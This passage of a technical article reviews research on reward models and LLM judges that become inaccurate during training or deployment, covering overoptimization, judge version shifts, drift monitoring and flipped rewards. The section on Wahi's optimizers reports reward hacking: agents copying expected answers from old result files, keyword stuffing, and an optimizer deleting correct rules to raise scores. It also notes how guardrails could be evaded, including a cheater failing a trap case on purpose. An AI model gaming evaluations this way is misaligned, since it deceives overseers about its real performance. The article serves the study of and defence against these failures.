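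In another experiment, Zhang paired a fast robot model with a slower model that rewrote its subgoals in words. The fast model succeeded in 58% of attempts on its own and 43% with the rewritten subgoals. On a second set of tasks, rewriting lowered the success rate by 42 percentage points, and a mechanism that undid unhelpful rewrites restored it to what the fast model achieved alone. The fast model therefore did better without the slower model than with poor subgoals from it. But in its solo runs, the fast model worked alone from the start and could presumably still read the original task, so it never lost guidance it depended on.

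None of these studies cuts off a trained upper level partway through a task, but HIRO's design suggests what might happen. Between decisions by the upper policy, a fixed formula subtracts the robot's progress from the subgoal, so "five meters forward" becomes "three meters forward" after the robot has moved two. If the upper policy disappeared and the formula kept running, the robot would head for the last target, where the remaining subgoal would be zero. In HIRO, a zero subgoal means "stay in the same position", whereas a weight vector of zeros has no clear meaning. The lower policy might not hold that position for long, since it usually received a new subgoal every few steps in training.

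## How does a fixed reward model go out of date?

HIRO's old records became misleading because the lower policy kept learning, and a fixed reward model can go out of date for a similar reason. Developers usually fit the reward model to pairs of answers that the policy wrote before reinforcement learning. Once the policy learns to write answers unlike any in those pairs, the reward model's scores for them are extrapolations.

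Training also pushes the policy toward the errors in these extrapolations, because it makes whatever scores well more likely. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives answer length as an example. Suppose that among the early policy's answers, longer ones were always better, so the reward model learned to score longer answers higher. Training then makes the policy's answers longer and longer, even after the extra words stop helping, because the score keeps rising. Gao and colleagues had seen this in other experiments, where policies wrote very long answers to questions that called for short ones.

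### How the true reward rises and then falls

To measure this effect without the expense of human raters, Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the true reward. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on preference labels it generated, then optimized a policy against the smaller models using either reinforcement learning or best-of-N sampling. The true reward rose at first and later fell, even as the smaller model's score kept rising.

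One of the prompts asked what is full of holes but still holds water. A small reward model gave its highest score to "A sponge" out of 10 answers, and to a description of a tornado out of 100. The small model's score rose from 0.23 to 0.90 between the two, while the true reward fell from 0.48 to −0.34. Results for single questions are noisy (the top-scoring answer out of 30,000 had a true reward of 0.55), but the averages over many questions followed smooth curves.

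Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the current policy and the starting one. The true reward, measured from the starting policy's average, was approximately

- d(α − βd) for best-of-N sampling
- d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

where α describes the initial gain and β how quickly it erodes. The peak is where the slope is zero. For best-of-N, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β), where the true reward is α²/(4β). For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β, so the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1), where the true reward is β × exp(α/β − 1). If optimization continues, the whole gain disappears at twice the peak distance for best-of-N and at 2.72 times the peak distance for reinforcement learning.

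For example, with α = 1 and β = 0.25, the true reward under best-of-N peaks at 1, when d = 2 and the KL divergence is 4. The divergence for best-of-N is log N − (N − 1)/N, so reaching the peak takes about 148 samples. With 60,000 samples, the divergence is 10 and the true reward falls to 0.66. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data from up to 1,000 samples, and the formula then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

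Ordinary noise in the reward model would not produce this decline. Suppose each score is the true reward plus unrelated noise, and both are normally distributed with the same variance. On average, the true reward then rises by half a point for each extra point of score, so it never falls as scores rise. For the true reward to fall, the errors must change as the policy changes. Gao and colleagues attribute most of β to the reward model's failures on unfamiliar answers.

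Larger reward models had a smaller β, which delays the peak. A KL penalty had the same effect on the true reward as stopping training earlier, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings. Their true reward was another model's score, so the curves don't measure any difference between that model and what people want.

Later work found the same curve in direct alignment algorithms, which train a policy on stored preference pairs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgments in place of the true reward and found that the reinforcement learning formula fit them well, with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for answer length did not prevent the decline. A stored set of comparisons can therefore go out of date even without a separate reward model.

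### Why unlimited old data may not be enough

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows that collecting more comparisons before training can fail to prevent the problem, even with unlimited data from the old policy.

Let L_old(θ) be the average error of a reward model with parameters θ on pairs of answers from the old policy, and L_new(θ) its average error on pairs from the current one. Adding more pairs from the old policy brings the reward model closer to the parameters that minimize L_old, but training the current policy requires the parameters that minimize L_new, which are generally different.

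Suppose that answers improve with length up to 500 words and then get worse, and that the reward model scores an answer by multiplying its length by a constant. If the old policy wrote 100 to 400 words, the longer answer won every comparison, so the constant is positive. Training on a million more comparisons from that policy would not change this. Once the policy writes 600 to 900 words, the shorter answer is always better, but the reward model still scores the longer one higher.

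The argument assumes that the reward model cannot represent human preferences exactly. If it could, unlimited old data would be enough in principle. A language model gives every possible answer some probability, so even very long answers would eventually appear, though in practice the old policy might almost never produce them.

### New labels and reweighted old ones

The most direct remedy is to collect new comparisons of the current policy's answers and retrain the reward model. Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit for a training run of total distance d, split into k equal stages with a fresh reward model for each. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the final true reward is β × d × log k higher than with a single reward model. With α = 1, β = 0.5 and a single reward model, the true reward peaks at 1.36 and falls back to zero at d = 7.39. Two stages covering the same distance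 would end at 2.56. Gao and colleagues did not test this prediction, and new human labels are expensive.

Ackermann and colleagues instead reuse the old comparisons, weighting each by the probability that the current policy would write both answers divided by the probability that the old policy would. If the current policy is three times as likely as the old one to write each answer, the pair counts nine times as much. In the length example, the few old comparisons between long answers would count for more.

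The first experiment used a small artificial problem and a reward model too simple to fit the true reward. When the reward model stayed fixed, the policy improved and then got worse. Retraining the reward model with the new weights restored its accuracy near the current policy, and after three rounds the policy was close to the best possible.

The language-model results were also better than with a fixed reward model, but the weights probably don't explain the improvement. Large weights make training noisy, so Ackermann and colleagues raised the weights to the power of 0.001, which turns 9 into 1.002 and even 10⁴⁰ into only 1.10. At each retraining, they also moved the reference point of the KL penalty to the current policy. In a summarization test with one run per method, standard training beat the reference summaries 59.6% of the time, and the full method beat them 71.7% of the time. Moving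 the KL reference while keeping the original reward model gave 67.5%, about two-thirds of the gain. The original reward model could evidently still guide a good deal of improvement once the penalty let the policy move further.

### Updating the reward model during training

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) introduces R2M, a method that also feeds the reward model the policy's hidden states, the internal vectors the policy computes while processing an answer. After each policy update, R2M pairs the highest-scoring answer to each prompt, treated as preferred, with the lowest-scoring one, treated as rejected. It uses these pairs to retrain only the parts of the reward model that read the hidden states and produce the score.

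The hidden states helped only when combined with this retraining. When the new parts stayed untrained, the policy's win rate on summarization was 50.6%, compared with 75.3% for an ordinary fixed reward model. Repeatedly retraining the scoring part alone on the reward model's own scores, without hidden states, gave 66.9%, which was also worse than leaving the model fixed.

*The Flip Side of RLHF* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes SAVE, a method that updates the reward model together with the policy. An added component estimates the average score that the policy's answers to a prompt will receive. SAVE treats answers that score well above this average as positive examples and those well below it as negative ones, then trains the reward model to widen the gap between the two groups' scores. It discards answers near the average, using a threshold that it gradually relaxes.

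None of these methods needs new human labels. The table shows one result for each.

| Method | Test | Fixed reward model | With the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting, with a moving KL reference | Summarization, 1-billion-parameter policy | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| R2M | Summarization, 2.8-billion-parameter policy | 75.3% | 81.6% |
| SAVE | AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark, adjusted for answer length | 51.7% | 54.2% |

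The policies, reward models and tests differ, so the sizes of these gains don't show which method is best. The reward models also improved. R2M raised accuracy on held-out comparisons from 72.3% to 77.4% with one policy and 78.6% with another, and SAVE raised the average on six benchmarks from 76.0 to 77.3. But these test sets are fixed, so they don't measure accuracy on the policy's latest answers, which is where a reward model goes out of date.

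Reweighting keeps the original human judgments as labels, while R2M and SAVE create labels from the reward model's own scores. If the reward model gives a bad answer a high score, that answer becomes a positive example and training raises its score further, unless what the model learns from other answers corrects the mistake.

### When the two models adapt to each other

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) raises a broader objection to joint updating, arguing that a policy and an evaluator that adapt to each other often settle on shared blind spots instead of removing them. For example, a reward model that favors long answers could train a policy to write them, then learn from those answers that length is good. The two would increasingly agree while the answers got worse.

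R2M did not drift toward longer answers. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy, its answers to AlpacaEval prompts averaged 2,011 on the benchmark's length measure, compared with 2,186 for training with a fixed reward model. A shared preference for some other feature could still go unnoticed.

In *Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation*, Batjargal and Tomuro (October 2026) tested a closer form of joint training. They trained a 3-billion-parameter coding model to write programs, choose the better of two programs and repair broken ones. All three tasks updated the same adapter, a small set of weights added to a frozen model. They trained a comparison model on program writing alone, using GRPO with rewards from unit tests.

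| After five rounds | Writing only | Writing, comparing and repairing |
|---|---|---|
| Training programs that passed their tests | 67.2% | 65.7% |
| HumanEval, a separate coding benchmark | 79.6% | 77.1% |
| KL divergence from the original model | 0.0024 | 0.0822 |

The original model had also scored 79.6% on HumanEval. A sixth round of joint training raised the pass rate on the training problems to 69.6%, but the HumanEval score was still below the original, at 77.4%. The average length of the programs used in the GRPO updates had fallen from 185 tokens to 86. Batjargal and Tomuro suggest that the short answers in the comparison task shifted the shared weights away from writing full programs.

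The HumanEval gap is about four problems, and each method had only one run, so the 34-fold difference in KL divergence is the stronger result. The experiment is only indirect evidence for shared blind spots, because unit tests supplied the reward in both cases and the model's own judgments never determined which programs training reinforced. Most of the extra training was on repair, and comparisons had only a twentieth of its weight. The study does show that learning to evaluate can interfere with learning to write when both use the same weights. R2M and SAVE keep the policy and the reward model separate, which avoids this interference but not the feedback from self-made labels.

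### Can a fixed judge stay accurate?

A general-purpose language model used as a judge was never fitted to the early policy's answers, but it too may become less reliable as the policy improves. In *Variation in Verification* (2025), Zhou, Xu and colleagues had Qwen2.5-72B check math solutions without an answer key. It rejected 68% of wrong solutions from a weak model, Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those from a strong one, Qwen3-32B. Gupta and Joshi cite this result in their October 2026 survey.

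Zhou and colleagues compared weak and strong models' errors on problems that every model had gotten wrong at least once, so the strong model's errors did not simply come from harder problems. Weak models often contradict themselves or make other visible slips. A strong model is more likely to make one early mistake, such as missing a case, and then reason consistently from it. A better judge may not make such errors much easier to catch, since GPT-4o was little more useful than a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model for filtering a strong model's answers.

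These results compare different models, not one policy at different stages of training. Gupta and Joshi point out that nobody had directly measured how a policy's progress during reinforcement learning affects its chances of producing errors that a verifier accepts. The change in a policy that gains a few points in training may be much smaller than the difference between an 8-billion- and a 32-billion-parameter model.

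*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, November 2026) followed a fixed judge through training. The judge had about 26 billion parameters and gave the probability that an answer was correct, without writing a critique. Agnihotri and Kapoor calibrated these probabilities on 1,024 labeled answers from four other models, then froze the judge and used its probabilities as rewards for Qwen3-1.7B. They also used an answer key to record whether each training answer was correct, but this did not affect the reward.

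Over 100 steps and 25,600 answers, the judge's average reward stayed 4 to 6 percentage points below the policy's true accuracy. If the policy had been learning to produce wrong answers that the judge accepted, the reward should have risen relative to accuracy. The judge's calibration error (the average gap between predicted and actual accuracy across ten ranges of reward) was 0.074, compared with 0.141 for a judge built on the same language model that took its probabilities from the model's next-word predictions. The policy's score on MATH-500 rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, almost the same as the 76.9% it reached when the reward came from the answer key.

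This is good evidence that a fixed judge can last through a short run, but calibration may not be the reason. The less calibrated judge also stayed fairly steady, at 9 to 13 points below the true accuracy. The policy it trained scored 75.5%, too close to the score of the better calibrated judge's policy to separate the difference from noise. The policy was also much smaller than the judge and improved by less than five points, so the run did not test what happens when a policy approaches its judge's ability.

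The calibration failed when Agnihotri and Kapoor ran a second experiment using only problems that the original policy usually got wrong. The judge's average probability of correctness was 0.28, but only 17% of the answers were correct. The calibration data had come from problems of mixed difficulty, where correct answers were more common. Agnihotri and Kapoor propose recalibrating on about a hundred labeled answers to hard problems. Even without recalibration, the policy improved to 74.1% on MATH-500, compared with 75.3% for a policy trained on the same problems with the answer key.

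## What changes when the judge in a pipeline is replaced or breaks?

Agnihotri and Kapoor's judge supplied rewards for training, but many pipelines act on a judge's scores directly. A research system may pursue only the proposals its judge ranks in the top 30%, and a company may release a new prompt only if the judge scores it above the old one. In these pipelines, a new judge takes effect from its first score because nothing has to be retrained. Developers often switch to a newer version of the judge without changing the judging prompt or the acceptance threshold.

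Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, tested the common expectation that newer judges are stricter. They collected 348 research proposals based on machine learning conference submissions, for which human reviewers had rated soundness and identified flaws. They then had three open models score the same texts with the same prompt, using an old and a new version of each: Qwen 3.5 and 3.6, Gemma 3 and 4, and Mistral-Small 3.1 and 3.2. Before each stage of the study, they registered the prompts, analysis code and planned tests.

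### Three ways a new judge can differ

Zhang and Yang model a judge's score as

score = g(w · z + b)

where z lists the judge's assessments of a proposal on several criteria, w gives the weight of each criterion, and b is a constant. The function g turns the result into the final score and always increases, so a higher weighted sum means a higher score. A new version of the judge can change b, w or g.

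Suppose a judge rates soundness and novelty, weights them 0.7 and 0.3, and accepts proposals that score at least 6. The table shows what happens if a replacement judge adds a point to every score, swaps the two weights, or gives nearly everything a 7.

| Proposal (soundness, novelty) | Old judge | Shifted scale | Swapped weights | Collapsed scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (8, 4) | 6.8 | 7.8 | 5.2 | 7 |
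| B (5, 8) | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.1 | 7 |
| C (3, 3) | 3.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 7 |
| Accepted | A | A and B | B | All three |

The developer can recalibrate for the shifted scale by raising the threshold to 7. Recalibrating can't fix the swapped weights, because proposals with the same old score can now have different new ones. For example, if one proposal is 1.5 points lower on soundness and 3.5 points higher on novelty than another, the old judge gives both the same score, but the new judge gives the first 2 points more. The developer has to rescore the earlier proposals with the new judge or keep the old one. When the scores have collapsed, there is nothing left to recalibrate, so the developer should withdraw the judge.

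### What the three replacements did

Zhang and Yang set aside 48 proposals as anchors, a fixed test set of 12 clean, 12 flawed and 24 unselected proposals. The other 300 formed the pool. The table gives the average shift, measured in standard deviations of the scores.

| Replacement | Shift on the anchors | Shift on the pool | Top 30% that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.31 more lenient | 0.33 more lenient | 37% |
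| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.30 stricter | 0.11 stricter | 39% |
| Mistral-Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.65 more lenient | 0.45 more lenient | 59% |

Both clear shifts were toward leniency, and Gemma's shift on the pool could be zero. Newer judges are therefore not always stricter, but three pairs are too few to show which direction is more common.

For Mistral, the average is misleading because the new version gave 93% of the pool the same score. It still wrote specific reasons for each proposal, which shared little wording. When Zhang and Yang asked it only to list defects, it found more in the flawed anchors (8.75 on average) than in the clean ones (8.0), a difference the old version had not shown. The new version could apparently distinguish between proposals, but its scores no longer reflected the differences.

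The collapse also depended on the prompt and the task. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning lowered the share of anchors that received the most common score from 90% to 65%, but changing how randomly the model sampled made little difference. On 48 code-review problems, the most common score made up only 31% of the total, and the new version separated correct from broken code about as well as the old one.

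The 59% turnover is close to the 70% expected by chance between two unrelated selections of 30%. But the new version did not cause all of it, because 38% of the old Mistral judge's top 30% changed when it scored the pool twice. Zhang and Yang compared the turnover between versions with the average turnover when each version ran twice, and found that replacement added about 12 percentage points for Qwen, 35 for Gemma and 14 for Mistral. In that comparison, Mistral's total turnover works out to only about 34%, rather than 59%. The new Mistral version gave equal scores to 86% of all pairs of proposals, so the way the software breaks ties may explain the difference.

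Gemma's ranking of the proposals changed the most. Its new version was 0.80 standard deviations stricter on the proposals that human reviewers had rated lowest and 0.43 more lenient on those they had rated highest. A judge could produce the same pattern by using more of the scale, without reordering anything. The stronger evidence of reordering is the 35 extra points of turnover and the fact that a straight-line conversion from old scores to new ones removed less than 8% of the variation in the shift between proposals. The new order was probably an improvement, because it correlated at 0.59 with the reviewers' soundness ratings, compared with 0.29 to 0.35 for the other five judges.

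Zhang and Yang also checked whether the new versions differed only because they had more subject knowledge. Giving both versions the same relevant facts about a proposal narrowed the gap by 0.06 standard deviations, which could be chance, and irrelevant facts narrowed it at least as much. The relevant facts covered only about 5% of the flaws that reviewers had found, so better evidence might have narrowed the gap further.

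### An audit of about 200 calls

Zhang and Yang suggest scoring the anchors with both versions before the new judge makes any real decisions, which takes about 200 calls. The developer then asks three questions in order:

1. Do more than half of the anchors get the same score, or does the new judge separate clean from flawed anchors by less than 0.30 standard deviations? If so, don't deploy it.
2. Do the two versions' rankings agree less with each other than each version's ranking agrees with its own on a second run? If so, rescore with the new judge or keep the old one.
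3. Do the versions disagree on more than 10% of accept-or-reject decisions? If so, recalibrate.

Answering the first question requires both tests. The new Mistral judge's separation was 0.24, so close to the limit that it triggered the warning in only 51% of random resamplings of the anchors. However, its share of identical scores was far above one-half.

Zhang and Yang chose the thresholds after seeing data from the three pairs, so two later pairs offer a fairer test. GPT-5.5 was 0.45 standard deviations stricter than GPT-5.4 on the anchors, and DeepSeek's larger v4 model was 0.42 more lenient than its smaller one. The audit recommended recalibration for both pairs. For the GPT pair, recalibration reduced disagreement over whether to accept 220 other proposals from 33% to 19%.

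However, the second question should also have applied to the GPT pair. The two versions' rankings had a correlation of 0.85 on the anchors, lower than the 0.89 and 0.92 that each version had with itself. The correlation for the Qwen pair, which Zhang and Yang describe mainly as a shifted scale, also fell below its own baselines. Replacing a judge can evidently both shift the scores and change their order, and recalibration repairs only the shift. The anchors were also an unreliable guide to the size of a shift. They overstated Gemma's and understated GPT's, which was 0.45 standard deviations on the anchors and 0.73 on the larger set.

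### Are newer judges closer to human labels?

*The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab, 2026) compared successive models' relevance ratings of search results with people's ratings, on a scale from 0 to 3. With one fixed prompt, replacing GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Mini reduced exact agreement with people from 55.8% to 35.6%. With another prompt, which breaks each query into a set of questions, the same replacement raised agreement from 39.0% to 45.1%. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite agreed with people more often than version 3.1 but misjudged 5.7% of the cases that the older version had judged correctly.

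*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) reports 18 comparisons between neighboring models in two families. Only two showed a reliable gain, both from increasing a Qwen3 judge from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters. Taking a majority vote among repeated runs of the same judge hardly helped, because the judge tended to repeat its errors. For the smallest Qwen3 judge, five votes raised accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%.

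The surrounding software can also change a score. In an experiment where two judges debated, Yang and colleagues' program counted any unreadable first verdict as a vote for answer A. Accuracy rose by up to 32 percentage points between the first verdict and the last, but the program did not record how often it used this default, so the researchers could not tell how much of the gain came from the debate.

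### Has the product changed, or its judge?

A company may not know that its judge has changed, since a provider can update a model or its instructions without notice. If the judge's scores for a product then fall, the product may have become worse or the judge may have become stricter. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) distinguishes these cases with a fixed set of anchors that people have already scored. The current judge rescores them at regular intervals. A change in the product can't affect the anchors, so only a change in the judge can move their scores.

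Suppose a product's average score falls from 0.80 to 0.70. The judge originally gave the anchors an average of 0.65. If the anchors still average 0.65, the product's answers have probably become worse. If they now average 0.55, the judge has become 0.10 stricter, which could account for the whole drop.

Single scores are noisy, so the monitor has to decide when a difference is large enough to act on. Li treats this as a betting game. The monitor starts with one unit of imaginary money and, to detect a stricter judge, multiplies it after each anchor by

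1 + λ(q − g)

Here g is the gap between the judge's score and the human score, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The average gap at the start is q, and λ is the size of the bet. If the judge hasn't changed, the money stays the same on average, and the probability that it ever reaches 100 is at most 1%. In the example, the drop of 0.10 becomes 0.05 after rescaling. With λ = 1 and no noise, the money grows by 5% per anchor and passes 100 after 95 anchors. At one anchor for every five product answers, detection takes about 475 product answers.

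The monitor can check this total after every anchor without raising the risk of a false alarm above the limit. Repeating an ordinary significance test does raise the risk above its limit. When Li ran one at the 5% level after every new anchor, it gave a false alarm in 75% of the streams where nothing had changed.

A second monitor detects drops in the product's scores. The system attributes the change to the judge if the anchor alarm sounds first, or within a set number of answers after the product alarm. Otherwise, it attributes the change to the product. Li tested the method on streams of 1,200 chatbot answers, with the change at answer 300. It detected the replacement of Gemini 3.1 Pro with the more lenient 3.5 Flash in all 60 runs. But a more lenient judge can't make the product seem worse, so this test could not show whether the method avoids wrongly attributing a judge change to the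 product.

A stricter judging prompt was the harder test. With a waiting period of 300 answers, the system correctly identified the judge as the cause in 110 of 120 runs, and in every run on a second dataset of summaries. With a period of 50 answers, it was correct in 91 of 120 runs on the first dataset. Results were much worse with too few anchors. In a simulation with 50 anchors, rescored once every 20 answers, the system wrongly identified the product as the cause in 98 of 120 runs because the product alarm went off long before the anchors had provided enough evidence.

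In half of these runs, the product had also become worse. Li still counts "judge" as the right verdict because the product's scores are unreliable once the judge has changed. A company that stopped investigating after that verdict would miss the product's decline.

### When the judge stays the same but the cases change

Anchors can't reveal a judge that scores old cases as before but agrees less with people on new ones. *PromptOps* (Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues, 2026) calls any such loss of agreement "judge drift", even if the judge has not changed. It simulates drift with streams of 500 messages from shopping conversations, which people had rated from 1 to 5 for problems such as bias and toxicity. The mix of human ratings changes abruptly after message 214.

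The published results imply that GPT-5.4-nano's average error with its original prompt rose from about 0.5 to 0.75 points on one kind of stream. It fell on the other two kinds, so a change of cases can also happen to reduce a judge's error.

Prompts tuned on recent human ratings were more vulnerable to the change. In one set of streams, an optimizer repeatedly rewrote the scoring rubric. Just before the change, the tuned prompt's error was 0.36, compared with about 0.8 for the original prompt. Just afterward, the tuned prompt's error was 1.10, compared with about 0.6 for the original. The tuned prompt's error rose to 1.33 after the next scheduled rewrite and fell to 0.44 only after the last one. Kleinkop and colleagues note this pattern is consistent with a rubric too specialized to the earlier messages, though they did not establish the cause.

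On another set of streams, updating the rubric faster, by rewriting it whenever the average error over 20 messages reached 0.4, lowered the overall error from 0.53 to 0.47. But the simulation supplied a human rating right after every judgment, while a real product would usually get ratings late and for only some messages.

### When an optimizer works against the judge

An optimizer that rewrites prompts to raise a judge's score can exploit the judge's errors, much as reinforcement learning exploits errors in a fixed reward model. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes months of running such optimizers for contract analysis, legal compliance and code review. The article reports eleven kinds of evaluation failure, though its catalog has twelve entries. The failures come from biased judges, faulty software or metrics, wrong labels, and optimizers or agents that exploit the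 score.

In one early run, the optimizer was supposed to bring a judge's ratings of code closer to human ones. It replaced the whole scoring rubric with a placeholder, and the judge stopped returning ratings in the required format. The software filled in a 3 out of 5 for every missing rating. Since 3 was closer to the typical human rating than the judge's original scores were, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system selected the broken prompt. A system that failed closed, as in the hardware tests described earlier, would have rejected that prompt.

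In another case, a program that converted human reviews into labels treated a missing marker as "no violation", so a contract without required tax clauses counted as compliant. The agent under test correctly reported the missing clauses, the judge marked this as an error, and the optimizer deleted the tax rules from the agent's prompt. Elsewhere, a judge of written explanations gave higher scores to those containing certain keywords, so another optimizer made the agent put them in every answer. This raised the score for reasoning from 23.1% to 80.0% without making the agent better at finding problems.

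Some agents found the expected answers in old result files and copied them. In a contract test, an agent that did this passed all 47 cases, but it passed only 68.1% without access to the files. One case exposed the cheating because its reference answer absurdly treated an ordinary period as a serious violation, so no honest agent would have passed it.

Rewriting the judge's rubric four times did not raise its exact agreement with the reference scores above the initial 46.3%. Requiring the judge to give its reasons before its score raised agreement from 42.6% to 51.9%. A model produced the reference scores for 39 of the 54 code repositories, so these percentages only partly measure agreement with people.

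### Guardrails and what they miss

Wahi responded by limiting the judge's authority. In the resulting system, PROCTOR, agents run without access to answer files. Separate models diagnose failures, write changes and review them, but none of these models can apply a change. Fixed rules, such as a check that the prompt still requests output in the right format, can reject a change even if the reviewing model approves it. The system also hides some test cases from the optimizer and adds cases that no agent could pass without cheating, so a perfect score triggers an investigation.

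Over about 50 rounds of optimization, these checks rejected or reversed 13 changes. The reviewing model had approved six of those changes, which then lowered the test score, once from 88.9% to 33.3%. These six cases support Wahi's decision not to rely on the reviewer alone.

The total is less convincing as a measure of what the guardrails prevented. It counts the placeholder rubric as a rejection, although Wahi reports that the automatic check promoted that prompt and only a human audit caught it. Two other rejections happened because the optimizer's instructions allowed more examples than the fixed rules did. Wahi also did not compare PROCTOR with the same system without its guardrails.

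The decision to keep a change still depends on the test score. If a label is wrong, deleting a correct rule can raise the score, and a check for falling scores will not catch the mistake. Wahi acknowledges several other gaps. The reviewing model can be persuaded, especially when the optimizer revises a rejected change in response to its comments. The fixed rules catch only the patterns their writers anticipated, and a careful cheater could fail the impossible case on purpose. Most of the hidden test sets contain only four to eight cases, too few to detect a small decline. Three kinds of failure have no mechanical fix, including a judge that penalizes a stray semicolon more than an illegal contract term.

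### Changing what the judge may overrule

The rule for using a judge's scores can matter as much as the judge itself. *When the Judge Should Not Decide* (Zhang, Goel and Ahmad, 2026) tested this by varying the selection rule while keeping the candidate answers and the judge, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model, the same. The simplest rules were to take the first answer, the most common answer or the answer the judge scored highest.

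The paper's own rule also has a model derive and check a new answer, called a repair. For questions about documents, the rule starts with the most common answer. The judge's favorite can replace it only if the favorite appears word for word in the documents and the most common answer does not. If neither appears but the repair does, the rule can use the repair instead. For arithmetic, the rule uses the repair whenever the software can read it.

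| Selection rule | GSM8K, 500 arithmetic problems | HotpotQA, 300 document questions | HotpotQA, 30 new questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 55.4% | 15.3% | 13.3% |
| Most common answer | 55.8% | 15.3% | 20.0% |
| Judge's favorite | 56.8% | 15.7% | 10.0% |
| Restricted rule | 58.2% | 17.3% | 26.7% |

On the large sets, letting the judge decide was hardly better than taking the most common answer. On the 30 new questions, which the researchers used only after finalizing the rule, letting the judge decide did worse than taking the first answer. The restricted rule chose the most common answer for 22 of these questions, the judge's favorite for four and the repair for four. It never replaced a correct majority answer with a wrong one.

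Zhang and colleagues attribute the improvement to limiting what the judge may overrule, but the repair also gives their rule an answer that the other rules never had. The arithmetic result can't support their explanation, because that part of the rule doesn't use the judge's preference. On the 30 new questions, the restricted rule got eight right and the judge got three, a gap that could be due to chance (p = 0.06). A fairer test would give the repair to every rule or to none.

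The word-for-word requirement also rejects correct answers that paraphrase a document, and it can accept a quoted phrase that doesn't answer the question. It protects a correct majority answer only if that answer appears in the documents. If it doesn't, the judge can still replace it with a wrong answer that does.

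## What does a component learn from a judge that is wrong?

When a judge's verdicts are used as training rewards, its errors can stay in the policy's weights even after the developer replaces the judge. The survey by Gupta and Joshi covers 58 studies of verifier errors and finds that the pattern of the errors matters more than their frequency. Random errors mostly slow learning, while false positives that the policy can learn to trigger can stop it from improving or destroy abilities it already had.

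### How random errors shrink the learning signal

Suppose a checker's errors depend only on whether an answer is right or wrong. A right answer then earns a reward of 1 with probability 1 − FN, where FN is the false-negative rate. A wrong answer earns 1 with probability FP, the false-positive rate. The difference between the two probabilities is

J = 1 − FP − FN

J, which statisticians call Youden's index, is the average reward for right answers minus the average reward for wrong ones. It equals 1 for a perfect checker. Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the average advantage is (1 − a) × J for right answers and −a × J for wrong ones, where a is the share of answers to the prompt that are right. Random errors therefore multiply the average learning signal by J.

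The table compares a perfect checker with three faulty ones. The last column uses the earlier example, in which the reference model solves a problem 10% of the time and β is 0.5. At the KL-penalized optimum, the ratio of right to wrong answers is the reference model's ratio multiplied by exp(J/β).

| FP | FN | Average reward of a right answer | Average reward of a wrong answer | J | Success rate at the optimum |
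|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1 | 0 | 1 | 45% |
| 30% | 20% | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 23% |
| 60% | 40% | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 10% |
| 70% | 50% | 0.5 | 0.7 | −0.2 | 7% |

When J is 0.5, right answers still earn more than wrong ones on average, but only by half as much as with a perfect judge. When J is 0, right and wrong answers earn the same on average, so the reward gives no information about which are right. When J is −0.2, wrong answers earn more on average, so training makes them more likely.

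A J of about 0.5 is realistic. Gupta and Joshi report that a language model checking MATH-500 answers accepted 33.6% of the wrong ones and rejected 16.2% of the right ones, which gives a J of 0.50. A rule-based checker accepted none of the wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of the right ones, which gives a J of 0.90.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derived how the share of wrong answers, p, changes under GRPO without a KL penalty:

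change in p = −η × (J/σ) × p²(1 − p)²

Here η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. J is the only quantity on the right that can be negative, so its sign alone determines whether p rises or falls. If J is positive, p keeps falling toward zero, and the checker's errors affect only how long this takes. When half the answers are wrong, the checker with a J of 0.5 makes p fall about half as fast as a perfect one. But with a KL penalty, a lower J leaves the policy with a lower success rate no matter how long training lasts, as the table shows.

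### A reward with its sign reversed

If a checker reverses every verdict, FP and FN are both 100% and J is −1. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler et al., 2019) describes an accidental case, in which a code change flipped the sign of the reward for a language model being trained to continue text with positive sentiment.

The researchers explain that such a flip would usually produce incoherent text. Negating "reward − β × KL" gives "−reward + β × KL", which rewards the model for moving away from ordinary language. But the same bug had also flipped the sign of the KL penalty, so the two reversals canceled for that term. The model learned to express negative sentiment in natural language, and the researchers describe the result as "not gibberish but maximally bad output".

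A working KL penalty therefore doesn't protect against a reversed reward. It kept the text fluent, which made the model better at the wrong task. Gupta and Joshi cite a more recent comparison in which training on negated grading criteria lowered a model's score from 23.4 to 2.9, while training on incomplete criteria lowered it much less.

### How well J predicts the results of training

Rad and colleagues tested their formula by training Qwen2.5-3B on Python problems with deliberately corrupted rewards. Accuracy on held-out problems rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative.

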